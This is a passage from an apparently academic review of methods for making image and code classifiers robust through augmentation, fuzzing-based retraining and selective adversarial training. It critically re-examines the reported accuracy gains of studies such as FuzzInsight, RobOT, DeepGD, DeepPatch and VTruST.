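Yoo and Yoon use their comparison to test a general explanation of why augmentation improves robustness. They start from the idea that a small change in the input often has the same effect as a small change in the weights. For example, if the output is the weight times the input, with weight 3 and input 2, then raising the input by 0.1 or the weight by 0.15 raises the output by 0.3. A network with a low loss on every input close to its training images should therefore also have a low loss for every set of weights close to its own, which is called being at a flat minimum.

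They prove this under the assumption that the augmentation can produce every image within some distance of the original. They then use an earlier result to bound the error on changed data by the sum of three terms:

- the training error on the augmented images,
- half the distance between the original and the changed data distributions,
- a term that shrinks as the augmentation covers a wider area around each image.

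Augmentation doesn't affect the second term, so the bound gives no reason to expect augmentation to help more against one kind of change than another. The assumption is also hard to satisfy, because rotating a photograph by every possible angle produces only a thin path through the space of nearby images.

The experiments support the account only partly. On CIFAR-10, AugMix, PixMix and RandAugment led to flatter minima than plain training on all three measures of flatness, and they also resisted corruption better. Yoo and Yoon also claim that gains grow with the share of altered images close to the original. On CIFAR-100, 9.9% of AugMix's images were within a small distance of the original, compared with 0.12% of PixMix's, yet PixMix had the lower error on corrupted images (35.14% against 42.64%). StyleAugment produced no images that close. It did badly on corruption, as the account predicts,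 but it had the highest accuracy of any method on PACS, another collection with several picture styles (83.7%, against 79.8% for plain training). Restyled images probably prepare a network for new styles because they resemble them, which has little to do with flatness.

### Losses in single classes

Average accuracy can rise on every test set while accuracy on some classes falls. If nine classes gain 3 points each and a tenth loses 20, average accuracy rises by 0.7 points. Amerehi and Healy cite work by Kirichenko and colleagues in which random cropping raised average accuracy but significantly lowered accuracy on some classes.

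Their own experiment measured how unevenly adversarial training affects ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The standard deviation of clean error across classes rose from 15.65 to 17.78 points with adversarial training. It would have stayed at 15.65 if every class had lost the same amount of accuracy. Part of the increase may arise because average error rose from 21% towards 50%, where classes have more room to differ. Under attack, the ordinary network had the most even error across classes, with a standard deviation of 4.71, but only because it misclassified nearly every image in nearly every class.

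Amerehi and Healy try to reduce the unevenness across classes by adding an extra output to the network for each kind of alteration used in training. Each label then gives 97% of its weight to the object and 3% to the alteration. This lowered average clean error from 32.18% to 26.70% and its standard deviation across classes from 17.78 to 16.76. The 5.73% reduction in class imbalances reported in the abstract is relative, and the standard deviation fell by about one point.

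Another of their measures can mislead in the same way as the attack success rate. To see which variations a network handles poorly, they divide its error on images with a certain feature, such as an unusual texture, by its overall error. Adversarially trained networks had lower, and so better, ratios than the ordinary network for texture and style. But the ratio also falls whenever overall error rises by a larger proportion than error on those images. A network with 30% error on unusual textures and 20% overall has a ratio of 1.5, while one with 40% and 32% has a better ratio of 1.25, although both of its error rates are higher.

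### What a transformed test set must contain

Showing that a method makes a network robust in general requires testing it on alterations that it didn't use in training. In GenCode, random choice and highest-loss selection both trained on the same refactorings used in the test, and *ActiveAugment* kept only part of its advantage on an alteration it had not trained on. The medical study has the same problem. It tests natural variation by changing the contrast of the images, and four of the seven methods, including RTDA, trained on contrast changes. The comparison therefore shows that training on contrast changes helps with contrast changes, but it is weak evidence of how the methods would perform on images from a new scanner or a different hospital.

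The test should also use more than one strength, because the ranking of methods can change with strength. Li, Fu and colleagues found that vein recognition broke down even at the lowest strength of the standard benchmark, so they added two milder ones. On the palm dataset VERA220, their results for ResNet18 with AutoAugment and MixUp were as follows.

| Test images | No augmentation | AutoAugment | MixUp |
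|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 71.45 | 80.82 | 95.27 |
| Mildest corruption | 69.59 | 75.43 | 85.51 |
| Middle | 61.99 | 62.01 | 75.05 |
| Strongest | 46.70 | 45.05 | 57.19 |

AutoAugment raises accuracy on clean images and under the mildest corruption, but lowers it under the strongest. MixUp is more accurate than no augmentation at every strength, but its lead falls from 24 points on clean images to 10 on the most corrupted ones. Averaging accuracy across strengths would hide both patterns.

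If someone might deliberately try to fool the network, the test needs a strong attack. AutoAugment's apparent gain in adversarial training mostly disappeared under AutoAttack, and the label method of Amerehi and Healy may have a similar problem. They report that it cut the error under a 40-step attack from 70.32% to 32.70%. That is 67.3% accuracy on attacked ImageNet images after ten passes of extra training, whereas the best ImageNet network of Huang and colleagues reached 56.42% under AutoAttack. The method's extra outputs may explain the high accuracy, because an attack that only tries to raise the loss can do so partly by disturbing the outputs for the alterations, which leaves the predicted object unchanged. An attack aimed only at the object classes would show how much of the gain is real.

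## Retraining a finished model on inputs it gets wrong

The methods described so far alter the data while a network trains, but software testers usually start with a finished network. They search for altered inputs that it gets wrong, train it further on some of them, and measure clean accuracy and robustness again. SENSEI, which searches for hard variants throughout training, reached worst-case accuracy 10 to 27 points higher than a procedure of this kind, but retraining can repair an existing network.

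The search for inputs a model gets wrong is often a form of fuzzing, which in software testing means feeding a program altered inputs until one makes it fail. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) applies fuzzing to image classifiers.

1. The fuzzer collects the test images that the network classifies correctly. These are the seeds.
2. It picks a seed and alters it, for example by changing the contrast or adding fog, rain or motion blur.
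3. If the network now gets the image wrong, the fuzzer saves the image as a failure. If the network is still right, the fuzzer checks whether the image made the network behave in a new way. It puts images that did so back in the queue for further alteration and discards the others.
4. After up to 15,000 rounds, the network trains on saved failures.
5. The testers measure its accuracy on the original test set and on failures that they kept out of the retraining.

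### Rules for choosing the inputs

The check in step 3 needs a definition of new behaviour, and many testers use coverage. A software test covers a line of code if it makes the program run that line. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. If the test images together push 600 of 1,000 neurons over the threshold, coverage is 60%, and an altered image that activates one more neuron shows new behaviour. A finer version divides each neuron's output range on the training data into equal sections (1,500 in FuzzInsight) and counts how many the test images reach. Boundary coverage counts outputs outside that range.

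Other criteria measure how far an altered image lies from known data in the network's internal representation. For distance-based surprise, let *a* be the nearest training image in the class that the network predicts for *x*, and *b* the training image from any other class that is nearest to *a*:

$$\text{surprise}(x) = \frac{\text{distance from } x \text{ to } a}{\text{distance from } a \text{ to } b}$$

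If these distances are 3 and 6, the surprise is 0.5. If another alteration moves the image to a distance of 4.5 from *a*, the surprise rises to 0.75 and the fuzzer keeps the image. Likelihood-based surprise estimates how rare the image's representation is among the training data. Another version measures the distance from the class average and adjusts for how much the class varies in each direction. The simplest criterion, latent space class dispersion, uses the plain distance from the class average.

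Neuron coverage is a poor guide to a network's errors. In *DeepGD*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) grouped misclassified test images with similar features and counted each group as one fault. They then compared rules for picking 100 images from the CIFAR-10 test set. On one network, images picked by neuron coverage revealed 13% or 21% of the faults that 100 images could have revealed, depending on the threshold. Images picked at random revealed 14%, those picked by two rules based on surprise revealed 31% and 35%, and those picked by their own method, DeepGD, revealed 59%.

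DeepGD looks for a set of images that are both uncertain and varied. It needs no labels, so people only have to label the images it picks. For uncertainty it averages the Gini score over the set:

$$\text{Gini}(x) = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

where the *p* are the predicted probabilities. With two classes, the score is 0.5 for an even split and 0.18 for probabilities of 90% and 10%. For variety it describes each image by the features that a separate pretrained network extracts, puts these in the rows of a matrix *F*, and computes the determinant of *FF*ᵀ. For two images this is the squared area of the parallelogram between their feature vectors. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 1, while the similar vectors (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) score only 0.01. A genetic algorithm starts with 700 random sets. It joins the most uncertain images of two sets, and replaces images that are fairly certain and add little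 variety. After 300 generations, DeepGD picks the set that comes closest to the best uncertainty and the best variety found.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *RobOT*, score inputs by the loss, for the same reason as the researchers who favour hard variants during training. But some seeds yield high losses much more easily than others, so the loss alone does not show whether the search has found the worst case near a particular seed. They therefore also use what they call the first-order loss:

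$$\text{FOL}(x') = \epsilon\, \|\nabla_x L(x')\|$$

where ε is the size of the allowed change and the rest is the steepness of the loss at the altered input. At a peak the slope is zero, so a small value suggests that the search has nearly reached the highest loss around the seed. One of their selection rules takes half of its inputs from the smallest values and half from the largest. The other divides the range of values into sections and draws equally from each. Retraining with either rule improved robustness more than retraining on the inputs with the highest Gini scores in all but one comparison.

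The Gini rule probably does worse because, like BADGE, it gives confident mistakes a low score. Choosing images by uncertainty also did badly in *Robust Active Learning* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2021), which compared ways to choose which images to label for adversarial training from scratch. Random choice gave higher accuracy under AutoAttack than ten established rules on all six networks, although several of those rules gave higher clean accuracy. The more a rule's choices differed from the whole pool, the less robust the network became. The paper's own rule draws images at every level of uncertainty in the same proportions as the pool, and it beat random choice on five of the six networks.

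### FuzzInsight's gain of 77.53 points

Vekariya and colleagues compared seven criteria, three based on single neurons and four on the internal representation. They combined each criterion with each of three rules for picking the next seed and ran every combination on four datasets, for 84 configurations in total. They retrained each network only on the failures found with one criterion and tested it on failures found with the others. The table shows averages over the criteria, with accuracies in percent.

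| Dataset | Clean, before | Failures found | Accuracy on failures, before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.98 | 163,327 | 2.66 | 89.44 | 86.78 |
| SVHN | 92.83 | 261,509 | 7.12 | 68.63 | 61.51 |
| Traffic signs | 99.69 | 190,984 | 1.13 | 77.94 | 76.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.00 | 923,289 | 0.39 | 85.44 | 85.05 |

The researchers report a mean gain of 77.53 points, with a mean loss of 0.37 points on the original test set and a worst loss of 2.35. They conclude that retraining makes networks more robust without harming clean accuracy.

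The gain is so large mainly because the fuzzer saves an image only if the original network gets it wrong, so that network scores close to zero on the test. Suppose a fuzzer alters 1,000 images and the original network gets 800 of them right. The other 200 become the test set, on which it scores 0%. If the retrained network gets 160 of those 200 right and still gets the other 800 right, the gain on the test set is 80 points, but accuracy on all 1,000 images rises only from 80% to 96%. If retraining also makes the network fail on 60 of the 800, accuracy on all 1,000 rises only to 90%, and the gain on the test set is still 80 points. Transformed accuracy, measured on randomly altered images whether or not the original network fails on them, would avoid this problem.

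The training and test failures also come from the same alterations and the same seeds, whichever criterion guided the search. On CIFAR-100 there are about 125 failures for each of the 7,400 seeds, so a held-out failure is often another altered copy of a photograph the network has just trained on.

This overlap also affects clean accuracy, because the seeds come from the test set used to measure it. Vekariya and colleagues regard that test set as independent, since no unaltered test image enters the retraining. But the retraining data include altered copies of test images that the network originally got right, which should help it keep classifying them correctly. Retraining normally fixes some errors and introduces others. Here the copies protect the right answers, so clean accuracy can rise even if the network has not improved in general. That may be why it rose by 3.6 points on CIFAR-100.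 Fuzzing one half of the test images and measuring clean accuracy on the other half would show whether this explains the rise.

### Why the seeds mattered more than the criteria

The choice of criterion made little difference to either accuracy. The fuzzer used the same seeds and alterations for all seven criteria and saved every misclassified image whatever its coverage, so the criterion could only affect which correctly classified images went back into the queue. Coverage under the different criteria also tends to rise together. On CIFAR-100, fuzzing guided by class dispersion reached 79.83% on the measure that divides each neuron's range into sections, while fuzzing guided by that measure itself reached 75.83%. Running times differed far more, at about two hours on average for class dispersion and more than two days for the section measure, so there is little reason to use the slower criteria.

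The rule for picking seeds mattered much more. An older method, TensorFuzz, mostly picks recently added images, so it keeps altering descendants of the same few seeds and used only 7% of the seeds on average. DeepHunter, which makes a seed less likely to be picked each time it is chosen, used 65%. Equalized Sampling, the new rule in FuzzInsight, stops altering a seed after about 100 turns and used 78%. Retraining on the failures TensorFuzz found lowered clean accuracy by 21.05 points on average and by 42.77 on CIFAR-100. Retraining on those found with Equalized Sampling raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 3.42 points.

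Given these results, the headline averages cannot cover all 84 configurations. TensorFuzz accounts for a third of them, and its losses alone would add 7 points to the mean loss, which is reported as 0.37. The averages seem to describe Equalized Sampling, perhaps with DeepHunter. Even the reported worst loss of 2.35 points is smaller than the 3.1-point loss on traffic signs in the detailed results.

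Vekariya and colleagues attribute TensorFuzz's losses to overfitting on a few images, which fits the evidence that diversity helps adversarial training. But the overlap with the test set would produce the same pattern. On CIFAR-100, the failures found by Equalized Sampling included altered copies of up to 99.4% of the seeds, compared with about a tenth for TensorFuzz. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of varied training data from the benefit of training on altered copies of the test images.

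### RobOT's small losses

RobOT searches for new cases, adds them to the original training data and retrains the network, repeating these steps until the network reaches a robustness target. Wang, Chen and colleagues measured clean accuracy after adding a tenth of the cases that two attacks had generated. The table gives this accuracy and two measures of robustness, all in percent. The first is the accuracy of networks retrained on attacked images and tested on failures found by three other testing tools, averaged over the tools. The second, from a separate experiment, is the gain in accuracy on attacked images after 20 minutes of RobOT's fuzzing.

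| Dataset | Clean, before | Clean, after | Accuracy on other tools' failures | Gain on attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.02 | 98.95 | 81.70 | 68.02 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.70 | 90.63 | 46.76 | 69.03 |
| SVHN | 88.84 | 87.13 | 31.88 | 39.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.39 | 90.13 | 21.97 | 27.36 |

All four are trade-offs by the definition used here, though the losses on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST amount to 7 test images out of 10,000. The loss on CIFAR-10 is much smaller than the 7.6 points that Bunzel found for published robust networks. One likely reason is that the attack was weak. It changed pixels by about 0.01, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than a third of the usual limit of 8 brightness levels.

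The reported gains are probably too high. Wang, Chen and colleagues describe one set of 20,000 attacked images per dataset. If they made these images by attacking the original network, the retrained network was never tested against attacks aimed at its own weaknesses. The failures from other tools are a harder test, and accuracy on them was 19 to 26 points lower on average than on the attacked images. FuzzInsight has no comparable test because all its failures come from one fuzzer.

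### DeepGD and the reused test images

Aghababaeyan and colleagues used DeepGD to choose 300 unaltered test images, added them to the training set and retrained their networks. They then measured accuracy on the original test set, including those 300 images, and on a larger set with five altered copies of every test image.

If a network gets all 300 images wrong at first and memorises them during retraining, its clean accuracy on a 10,000-image test set that includes them rises by 3 points, even if it does no better on new images. On SVHN, which has 26,032 test images, memorising could add at most 1.2 points. DeepGD searches for uncertain images, which are often misclassified, so a good part of this increase may occur in practice. The table compares the limit with the reported gains, all in percentage points except the starting accuracy.

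| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy before (%) | Clean gain | Limit from memorising | Gain on altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, smaller | 84.50 | 11.10 | 3.0 | 14.76 |
| MNIST, larger | 87.85 | 9.26 | 3.0 | 15.82 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.00 | 4.17 | 3.0 | 7.69 |
| CIFAR-10, plain | 82.93 | 3.53 | 3.0 | 6.85 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 86.00 | 2.50 | 3.0 | 6.18 |
| SVHN | 88.00 | 1.24 | 1.2 | 1.26 |

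Memorising could explain the whole clean gain for ResNet20 and nearly all of it for SVHN and the plain CIFAR-10 network. The large gains on MNIST need another explanation, possibly undertraining. Aghababaeyan and colleagues deliberately undertrained some networks to leave room for improvement, and their larger MNIST network has the same design as one that reached 99.02% in RobOT. More training on the original data might have raised their network's accuracy as much as retraining did.

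They acknowledge that the altered copies are the better test because the retraining used none of them. The copies still include five versions of each of the 300 images, so the same limits apply, but the gains on CIFAR-10 are about twice the limit. DeepGD had the largest gains among four selection rules in every row, on both test sets. Random choice was not among the four, so it is unclear how much of each gain came from careful selection rather than the extra training.

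### DeepPatch keeps the original network

*DeepPatch* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) avoids the loss of clean accuracy by leaving the original weights unchanged. It works on convolutional networks, whose layers consist of many small filters that each respond to a pattern in the image. DeepPatch switches off one filter at a time and measures accuracy on altered images. In each layer, it then adds replacements for the quarter of the filters whose removal helps most or hurts least, and trains only those replacements on clean and altered images together.

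The finished network contains both sets of filters and chooses between them for each input. It runs both sets in the first layer and computes the share of outputs that are active in only one of them. If the originals activate one position out of four and the replacements activate all four, the share is 75%. A high share suggests an altered image. The network uses the replacements in every layer if the share is above a threshold, set halfway between the average shares for clean and altered images. If the share is below the threshold, the network computes exactly what it did before retraining.

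The table compares DeepPatch with retraining on inputs chosen by RobOT's rule or by the highest Gini score. Each cell gives the accuracy on clean images and the average accuracy over clean images and six strengths of blur, both in percent.

| Network | Original | RobOT's rule | Highest Gini | DeepPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet32 | 93.53 / 42.29 | 85.66 / 75.93 | 86.01 / 74.11 | 93.53 / 74.90 |
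| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 93.12 / 42.33 | 85.89 / 76.01 | 84.28 / 71.87 | 93.05 / 76.03 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG13 | 74.63 / 27.14 | 66.57 / 48.28 | 64.28 / 46.88 | 74.63 / 53.69 |
| CIFAR-100, ShuffleNetV2 | 72.63 / 27.11 | 62.86 / 49.86 | 59.69 / 45.65 | 72.27 / 56.00 |

DeepPatch keeps almost all the clean accuracy and is about as robust as the other methods on CIFAR-10 and more robust on CIFAR-100. Its weak point is mild blur, where the choice between the two sets of filters is hardest. At the second-lowest blur strength, the patched ResNet32 classifies 61.46% of images correctly, compared with 81.39% with RobOT's rule, probably because DeepPatch sends many of these images to the original filters.

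On two networks, clean accuracy matches the original to two decimal places, which is surprisingly good for a simple threshold. The code printed in *DeepPatch* makes one decision for each batch. If each test batch contained only clean images or only equally blurred ones, that decision would be much easier than one for a single photograph. The threshold also comes from images with the same kind of blur as the test images, so images with damage that hardly changes the first layer's outputs could be sent to the wrong filters.

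### How much original data stays in the mix

RobOT's rule lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.7 points in tests by Wang, Chen and colleagues, who invented it, but by 7 to 10 points in tests by Wei, Wang and colleagues. Wang, Chen and colleagues added new cases to the entire original training set, usually training for ten more passes. Wei, Wang and colleagues used the rule to pick a tenth of a training set in which about half the images were blurred, and trained on that tenth alone for 50 passes. The smaller share of original data probably explains part of the difference. The alterations differed too, and the strongest blur reduced the original CIFAR-10 networks' accuracy to about 15%.

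Clean accuracy can fall even when retraining includes all the original data. Guo and colleagues retrained networks on all their training data plus attacked versions of 1% of the test images, and compared them with networks adversarially trained on the training data alone. On Fashion-MNIST, clean accuracy fell from 72.55% to between 63.77% and 69.46%, depending on the rule for selecting images. With one CIFAR-10 network, it rose from 69.54% to between 75.19% and 76.34%. These changes probably come from the retraining run itself, since at most 100 added images could hardly cause changes of this size. Raising the share to 4% made little further difference in either case.

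FuzzInsight, by contrast, retrained only on altered images. Its small losses suggest that original data may be unnecessary when the altered images come from many seeds, but they depend on test images that the fuzzer had already used. Without such broad seed coverage, retraining on altered images alone was the most damaging method in any of these studies.

Keeping the loss of clean accuracy small therefore seems to require fairly mild alterations and either plenty of original data or altered data made from a wide range of images. None of the five studies varied the share of altered data from 0% to 100% while keeping the network, the alterations and the amount of training fixed, so the size of each effect is unknown.

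## Setting the balance between the two accuracies on purpose

The share of original data in the training mix affects how much clean accuracy a network keeps, but people rarely choose that share to reach a particular balance between clean accuracy and robustness. Some methods give the user a number meant to set this balance directly. The simplest way to use such a number is to choose between models after training.

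### A weighted score

The score combines the two accuracies using a weight λ between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score}(\lambda) = \lambda \cdot \text{clean} + (1-\lambda)\cdot \text{transformed}$$

If a share λ of the inputs in real use are unaltered and the rest resemble the transformed test set, the score is the share of inputs the model will get right.

Dong and colleagues provide a pair of results to try it on, for GraphCodeBERT on Google Code Jam (GCJ), where the model has to recognise who wrote a program. GenCode, which trains on the highest-loss variants, reached 97.93% clean and 89.78% transformed accuracy. BADGE, which prefers uncertain and varied ones, reached 96.88% and 90.01%. GenCode is 1.05 points ahead on clean accuracy and 0.23 behind on transformed accuracy, so its lead in the score is

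$$1.05\lambda - 0.23(1-\lambda) = 1.28\lambda - 0.23$$

This is zero at λ = 0.23/1.28, or about 0.18, so BADGE scores higher than GenCode only if unaltered programs make up less than about 18% of the inputs. With equal weights, GenCode scores 93.9 and BADGE 93.4. Selection by influence functions (97.98% and 88.97%) is also on the Pareto front and scores highest if λ is above about 0.94.

Each of the 132 test programs accounts for 0.76 percentage points of accuracy. If BADGE had got one more altered program wrong in each run, its transformed accuracy would have been 89.25%, and GenCode would beat it at every λ. If GenCode had got one more wrong instead, BADGE would win up to λ = 0.49, so the threshold of 0.18 means very little. The reported spread between runs is smaller than 0.76 points, but it doesn't include the variation that would come from testing on a different set of 132 programs.

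The calculation also assumes that the user knows the mix of inputs and that the altered ones resemble the randomly refactored programs in the test. Someone trying to hide who wrote a program would instead look for a rewriting that fools the model, and in that case the formula should use accuracy under attack. Some errors may also be more serious than others. If half the inputs are altered and an error on those is three times as serious, the right weight is λ = 0.25, not 0.5.

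A weighted score can also miss a good compromise. Suppose three methods have clean and transformed accuracies of 96/80, 92/84 and 90/90. All three are on the Pareto front, but the second does not have the highest score at any λ. It is still the only choice for someone who needs at least 91% clean and 83% transformed accuracy.

With adversarial accuracy in place of transformed accuracy, equal weights can favour a network that has no defence at all. *Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation* (2023) uses equal weights, and an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 93.35% clean and 0% adversarial accuracy still scores 46.68%. *On Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses the harmonic mean instead, which is zero if either accuracy is zero:

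$$\frac{2 \cdot \text{clean} \cdot \text{adversarial}}{\text{clean} + \text{adversarial}}$$

It also offers a version weighted by the user's preference. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) ranks its models by the unweighted harmonic mean.

The formula used to combine clean and adversarial accuracy can change which network ranks higher. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, report 58.46% clean and 0% adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-100 for ordinary training, and 43.54% and 14.21% for adversarial training. An equally weighted average ranks ordinary training slightly higher (29.2 to 28.9), while the harmonic mean ranks it far lower (0 to 21.4). If half of all inputs are attacks, the equally weighted average is the better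 guide, because the network with ordinary training would get more inputs right overall. The harmonic mean can't be read as the share of inputs a network gets right, but it suits people who consider a network with no robustness useless.

### VTruST

Das, Nag and colleagues (2024), in *VTruST*, use the weight earlier, to choose the training data. They value a training example by how much one update on it lowers the loss on a validation set, which is a set of examples that the network doesn't train on:

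$$v = L(\text{before the update}) - L(\text{after the update})$$

They compute this on the original validation images for accuracy and on altered ones for robustness, and combine the two:

$$V = \lambda\, V_{\text{accuracy}} + (1-\lambda)\, V_{\text{robustness}}$$

Suppose an update on one image lowers the loss on the original validation images by 0.03 and raises it on the altered ones by 0.01. With λ = 0.5, the image's value is 0.015 − 0.005 = 0.01. With λ = 0.2 it is 0.006 − 0.008 = −0.002, so training on the image does more harm than good. (The paper prints the two losses in the robustness value the other way round, presumably by mistake.)

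Measuring every update exactly would take too long, so VTruST estimates the effects from gradients. An update on a training image lowers the loss on a validation image if their gradients point in similar directions. Each training image therefore gets a list of estimated effects, one for each validation image. VTruST looks for a small set of images whose lists, suitably weighted, add up to the effect of training on all the data. It does this in one run through the training process:

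1. It adds images to the set until the set reaches the size the user chose.
2. For each later image, it checks how well that image's list matches the part of the total effect that the current set doesn't explain.
3. If swapping the new image for one in the set would improve the match, it makes the swap.
4. It recomputes the weights of the images in the set.

The standard algorithm for this problem, orthogonal matching pursuit, goes through all the training data for every image it adds. By the paper's count, VTruST needs 40% as many operations when it keeps 60% of the data.

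The images come from an augmented training set that contains more of the alterations that networks handle badly. To build it, Das and colleagues train one network on each kind of alteration and test every network on every kind. To score an alteration, they take the accuracy of the network trained on it, subtract the average accuracy of the others, and divide the result by the first figure. If the network trained on noise gets 90% of noisy images right and the others average 45%, noise scores 0.5. If the figures for brightness are 92% and 82.8%, brightness scores 0.1, so the training set gets five times as many noisy images as brightened ones. They then train a network on this mix, measure how far it still falls short on each alteration, and resample in proportion to the shortfalls. They repeat this until the average accuracy stops improving.

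The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy on corrupted images, in percent, for ResNet-18.

| Training data | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images only | 99.35 / 87.00 | 95.64 / 83.95 | 63.98 / 23.36 |
| AugMax | 97.62 / 88.79 | 94.74 / 86.44 | 54.82 / 40.98 |
| Augmented, equal shares | 99.34 / 97.12 | 94.84 / 89.06 | 60.92 / 26.87 |
| Augmented, shares by difficulty | 99.36 / 97.31 | 94.90 / 90.13 | 62.04 / 42.04 |
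| VTruST, 60% of the row above | 99.12 / 97.09 | 94.77 / 89.21 | 60.88 / 41.50 |
| VTruST, 40% | 99.04 / 96.29 | 94.74 / 88.23 | 57.30 / 39.69 |

Compared with training on the original images, VTruST loses some clean accuracy and gains accuracy on corrupted images on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, training on the 60% subset lowers clean accuracy by 0.9 points and raises accuracy on corrupted images by 5.3 points. The gain comes from the augmented data, and selecting a subset loses a little of it but makes the training set smaller. Sampling by difficulty had the largest effect on Tiny ImageNet, where it added 15 points on corrupted images.

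Clean and robust accuracy both fall as the subset shrinks, so its size doesn't set the balance between them. The weight λ should do that, but Das and colleagues don't state which λ they used for the images or show the effect of changing it. Their curves for different λ come from social data such as census records, and they plot fairness between groups against error or robustness. So we don't know whether λ can reliably trade clean accuracy for robustness on images.

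With 60% of the CIFAR-10 data, VTruST beat an earlier selection method, SSR, which reached 93.77% clean and 88.00% robust accuracy. The image experiments don't compare VTruST with a random subset. The experiments on two physics datasets do, though robustness there means robustness to flipped labels instead of altered inputs. With 40% of the data from one of these datasets, a random subset reached 73.05% clean and 61.11% robust accuracy, and VTruST reached 80.33% and 78.36%.

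Das and colleagues suggest choosing λ by setting a minimum for one accuracy and searching for the best value of the other. If the user wants at least 94.5% clean accuracy and λ = 0.5 gives 94.8%, the next try is 0.25. If that gives 94.2%, the next is 0.375. This works only if each accuracy changes steadily with λ, and every try needs a new training run. Das and colleagues don't specify which data to use for the search. As described in the algorithm, the sampling by difficulty uses accuracy on altered test images, so the mix of alterations was probably fitted to the test images. That would inflate the results on corrupted images in the last three rows of the table.

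### Attacking only some of the training images

Standard adversarial training attacks every image. If it attacked only some of them, the network would see more unaltered images, which should help clean accuracy, and training would take less time.

*Adversarial training with informed data selection* (Mendonça, Maroto and colleagues, 2023) combines each batch of images with attacked copies, computes the loss of each, and updates the network using only the half with the highest losses. Suppose four images have losses of 0.1, 0.4, 1.5 and 2.2, and their attacked copies have losses of 0.9, 1.8, 2.6 and 3.0. The method keeps the three attacked copies with losses of 3.0, 2.6 and 1.8, and the original image with a loss of 2.2. It uses the ordinary loss with no separate weight for clean accuracy, and the unaltered images it selects keep clean accuracy up.

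On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, Mendonça and colleagues report, only in plots, higher clean accuracy than full adversarial training and about the same adversarial accuracy. The method has to attack every image before ranking them, so training took only 2% less time than using the whole combined batch (19,771 seconds instead of 20,200).

The paper reports that the method at first selects more attacked copies than originals, but selects more originals after a few passes through the data. This is puzzling because an attack raises the loss, so whenever the method selects an original, it should also select the attacked copy, and originals could never be the majority. The formula printed for the loss might explain this. It subtracts the label where it should subtract the network's output for the correct class, so it would rank images by the overall size of the outputs, which could favour images that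 the network is confident about. If the code contains the same mistake, the method was not selecting by loss.

Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, choose the images before attacking them, which saves more time. Their method, Selective Adversarial Training, has two selection rules. The first uses the margin, which is the network's output for the correct class minus its highest output for any other class. The chance of selecting an image is inversely proportional to the size of its margin. For four images with margins of 0.1, 0.5, 2 and −4, the chances are about 78%, 16%, 4% and 2%. The rule ignores the margin's sign, so it rarely picks images that the network gets confidently wrong. The second rule, gradient matching, favours images whose gradients point in the same direction as the average gradient of the batch.

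By default the method attacks a quarter of each batch. The training loss has a separate term for clean accuracy:

$$L = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} L(f(x_i^{*}), y_i) \;+\; \lambda\, \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} L(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here *S* is the set of selected images, *x\** is the attacked version of an image, and *B* is the number of images in the batch. A larger λ gives more weight to unaltered images. Because the first term averages over the selected images only, each attacked image has four times the weight of an unaltered one when λ = 1.

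Asante and colleagues later tested both methods, selecting 30% of each batch, and averaged the results over three runs. The table gives clean and adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent. The attack uses 40 steps in the first column of results and 50 in the second.

| Training | Ye and colleagues | Asante and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.27 / 11.55 | 83.46 / 0.00 |
| Full adversarial | 78.73 / 38.02 | 73.87 / 36.09 |
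| Random images attacked | 71.28 / 30.23 | 72.76 / 31.00 |
| Margin rule | 79.32 / 40.25 | 73.84 / 31.46 |
| Gradient matching | 73.48 / 32.19 | not tested |
| Informed data selection | not tested | 71.69 / 32.21 |

In the original experiment, the margin rule beat full adversarial training on both accuracies, and gradient matching was worse on both. In the later one, the margin rule lost 4.6 points of adversarial accuracy without gaining any clean accuracy, and did about as well as random choice. The results differ less on MNIST. Ye and colleagues report 98.11% clean and 91.25% adversarial accuracy for the margin rule, against 97.78% and 91.14% for full adversarial training. Asante and colleagues report a small trade-off, with 98.86% clean and 92.32% adversarial accuracy for the margin rule, against 98.71% and 93.86% for full adversarial training.

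Both experiments have problems. The attack in the first seems to have been weak, because an ordinary CIFAR-10 network should score close to zero under a 40-step attack, but this one scored 11.55%. Ye and colleagues also announce results under AutoAttack but don't report any. In the second experiment, the margin rule took 99 minutes, while full adversarial training took 19. Computing a margin takes only one pass through the network, so the code may not match the original method, which Ye and colleagues found to be 22% faster than full training. For informed data selection, Asante and colleagues also selected only 30% of the combined batch, whereas Mendonça and colleagues recommend half. When Asante and colleagues lowered the share to 20%, clean accuracy fell to 44.66%, probably because attacked copies with high losses crowded out the unaltered images.

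The margin rule mostly attacks images near the decision boundary. Wang, Ye and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about what these images contribute to adversarial training.

Asante and colleagues propose using augmentation to decide which images to attack. Their method, AGAT, alters each image with IDBH, the scheme of Li and Spratling, and measures how much the network's outputs change relative to the change in the image:

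$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{\|f(x) - f(\tilde{x})\|}{\|x - \tilde{x}\| + \eta}$$

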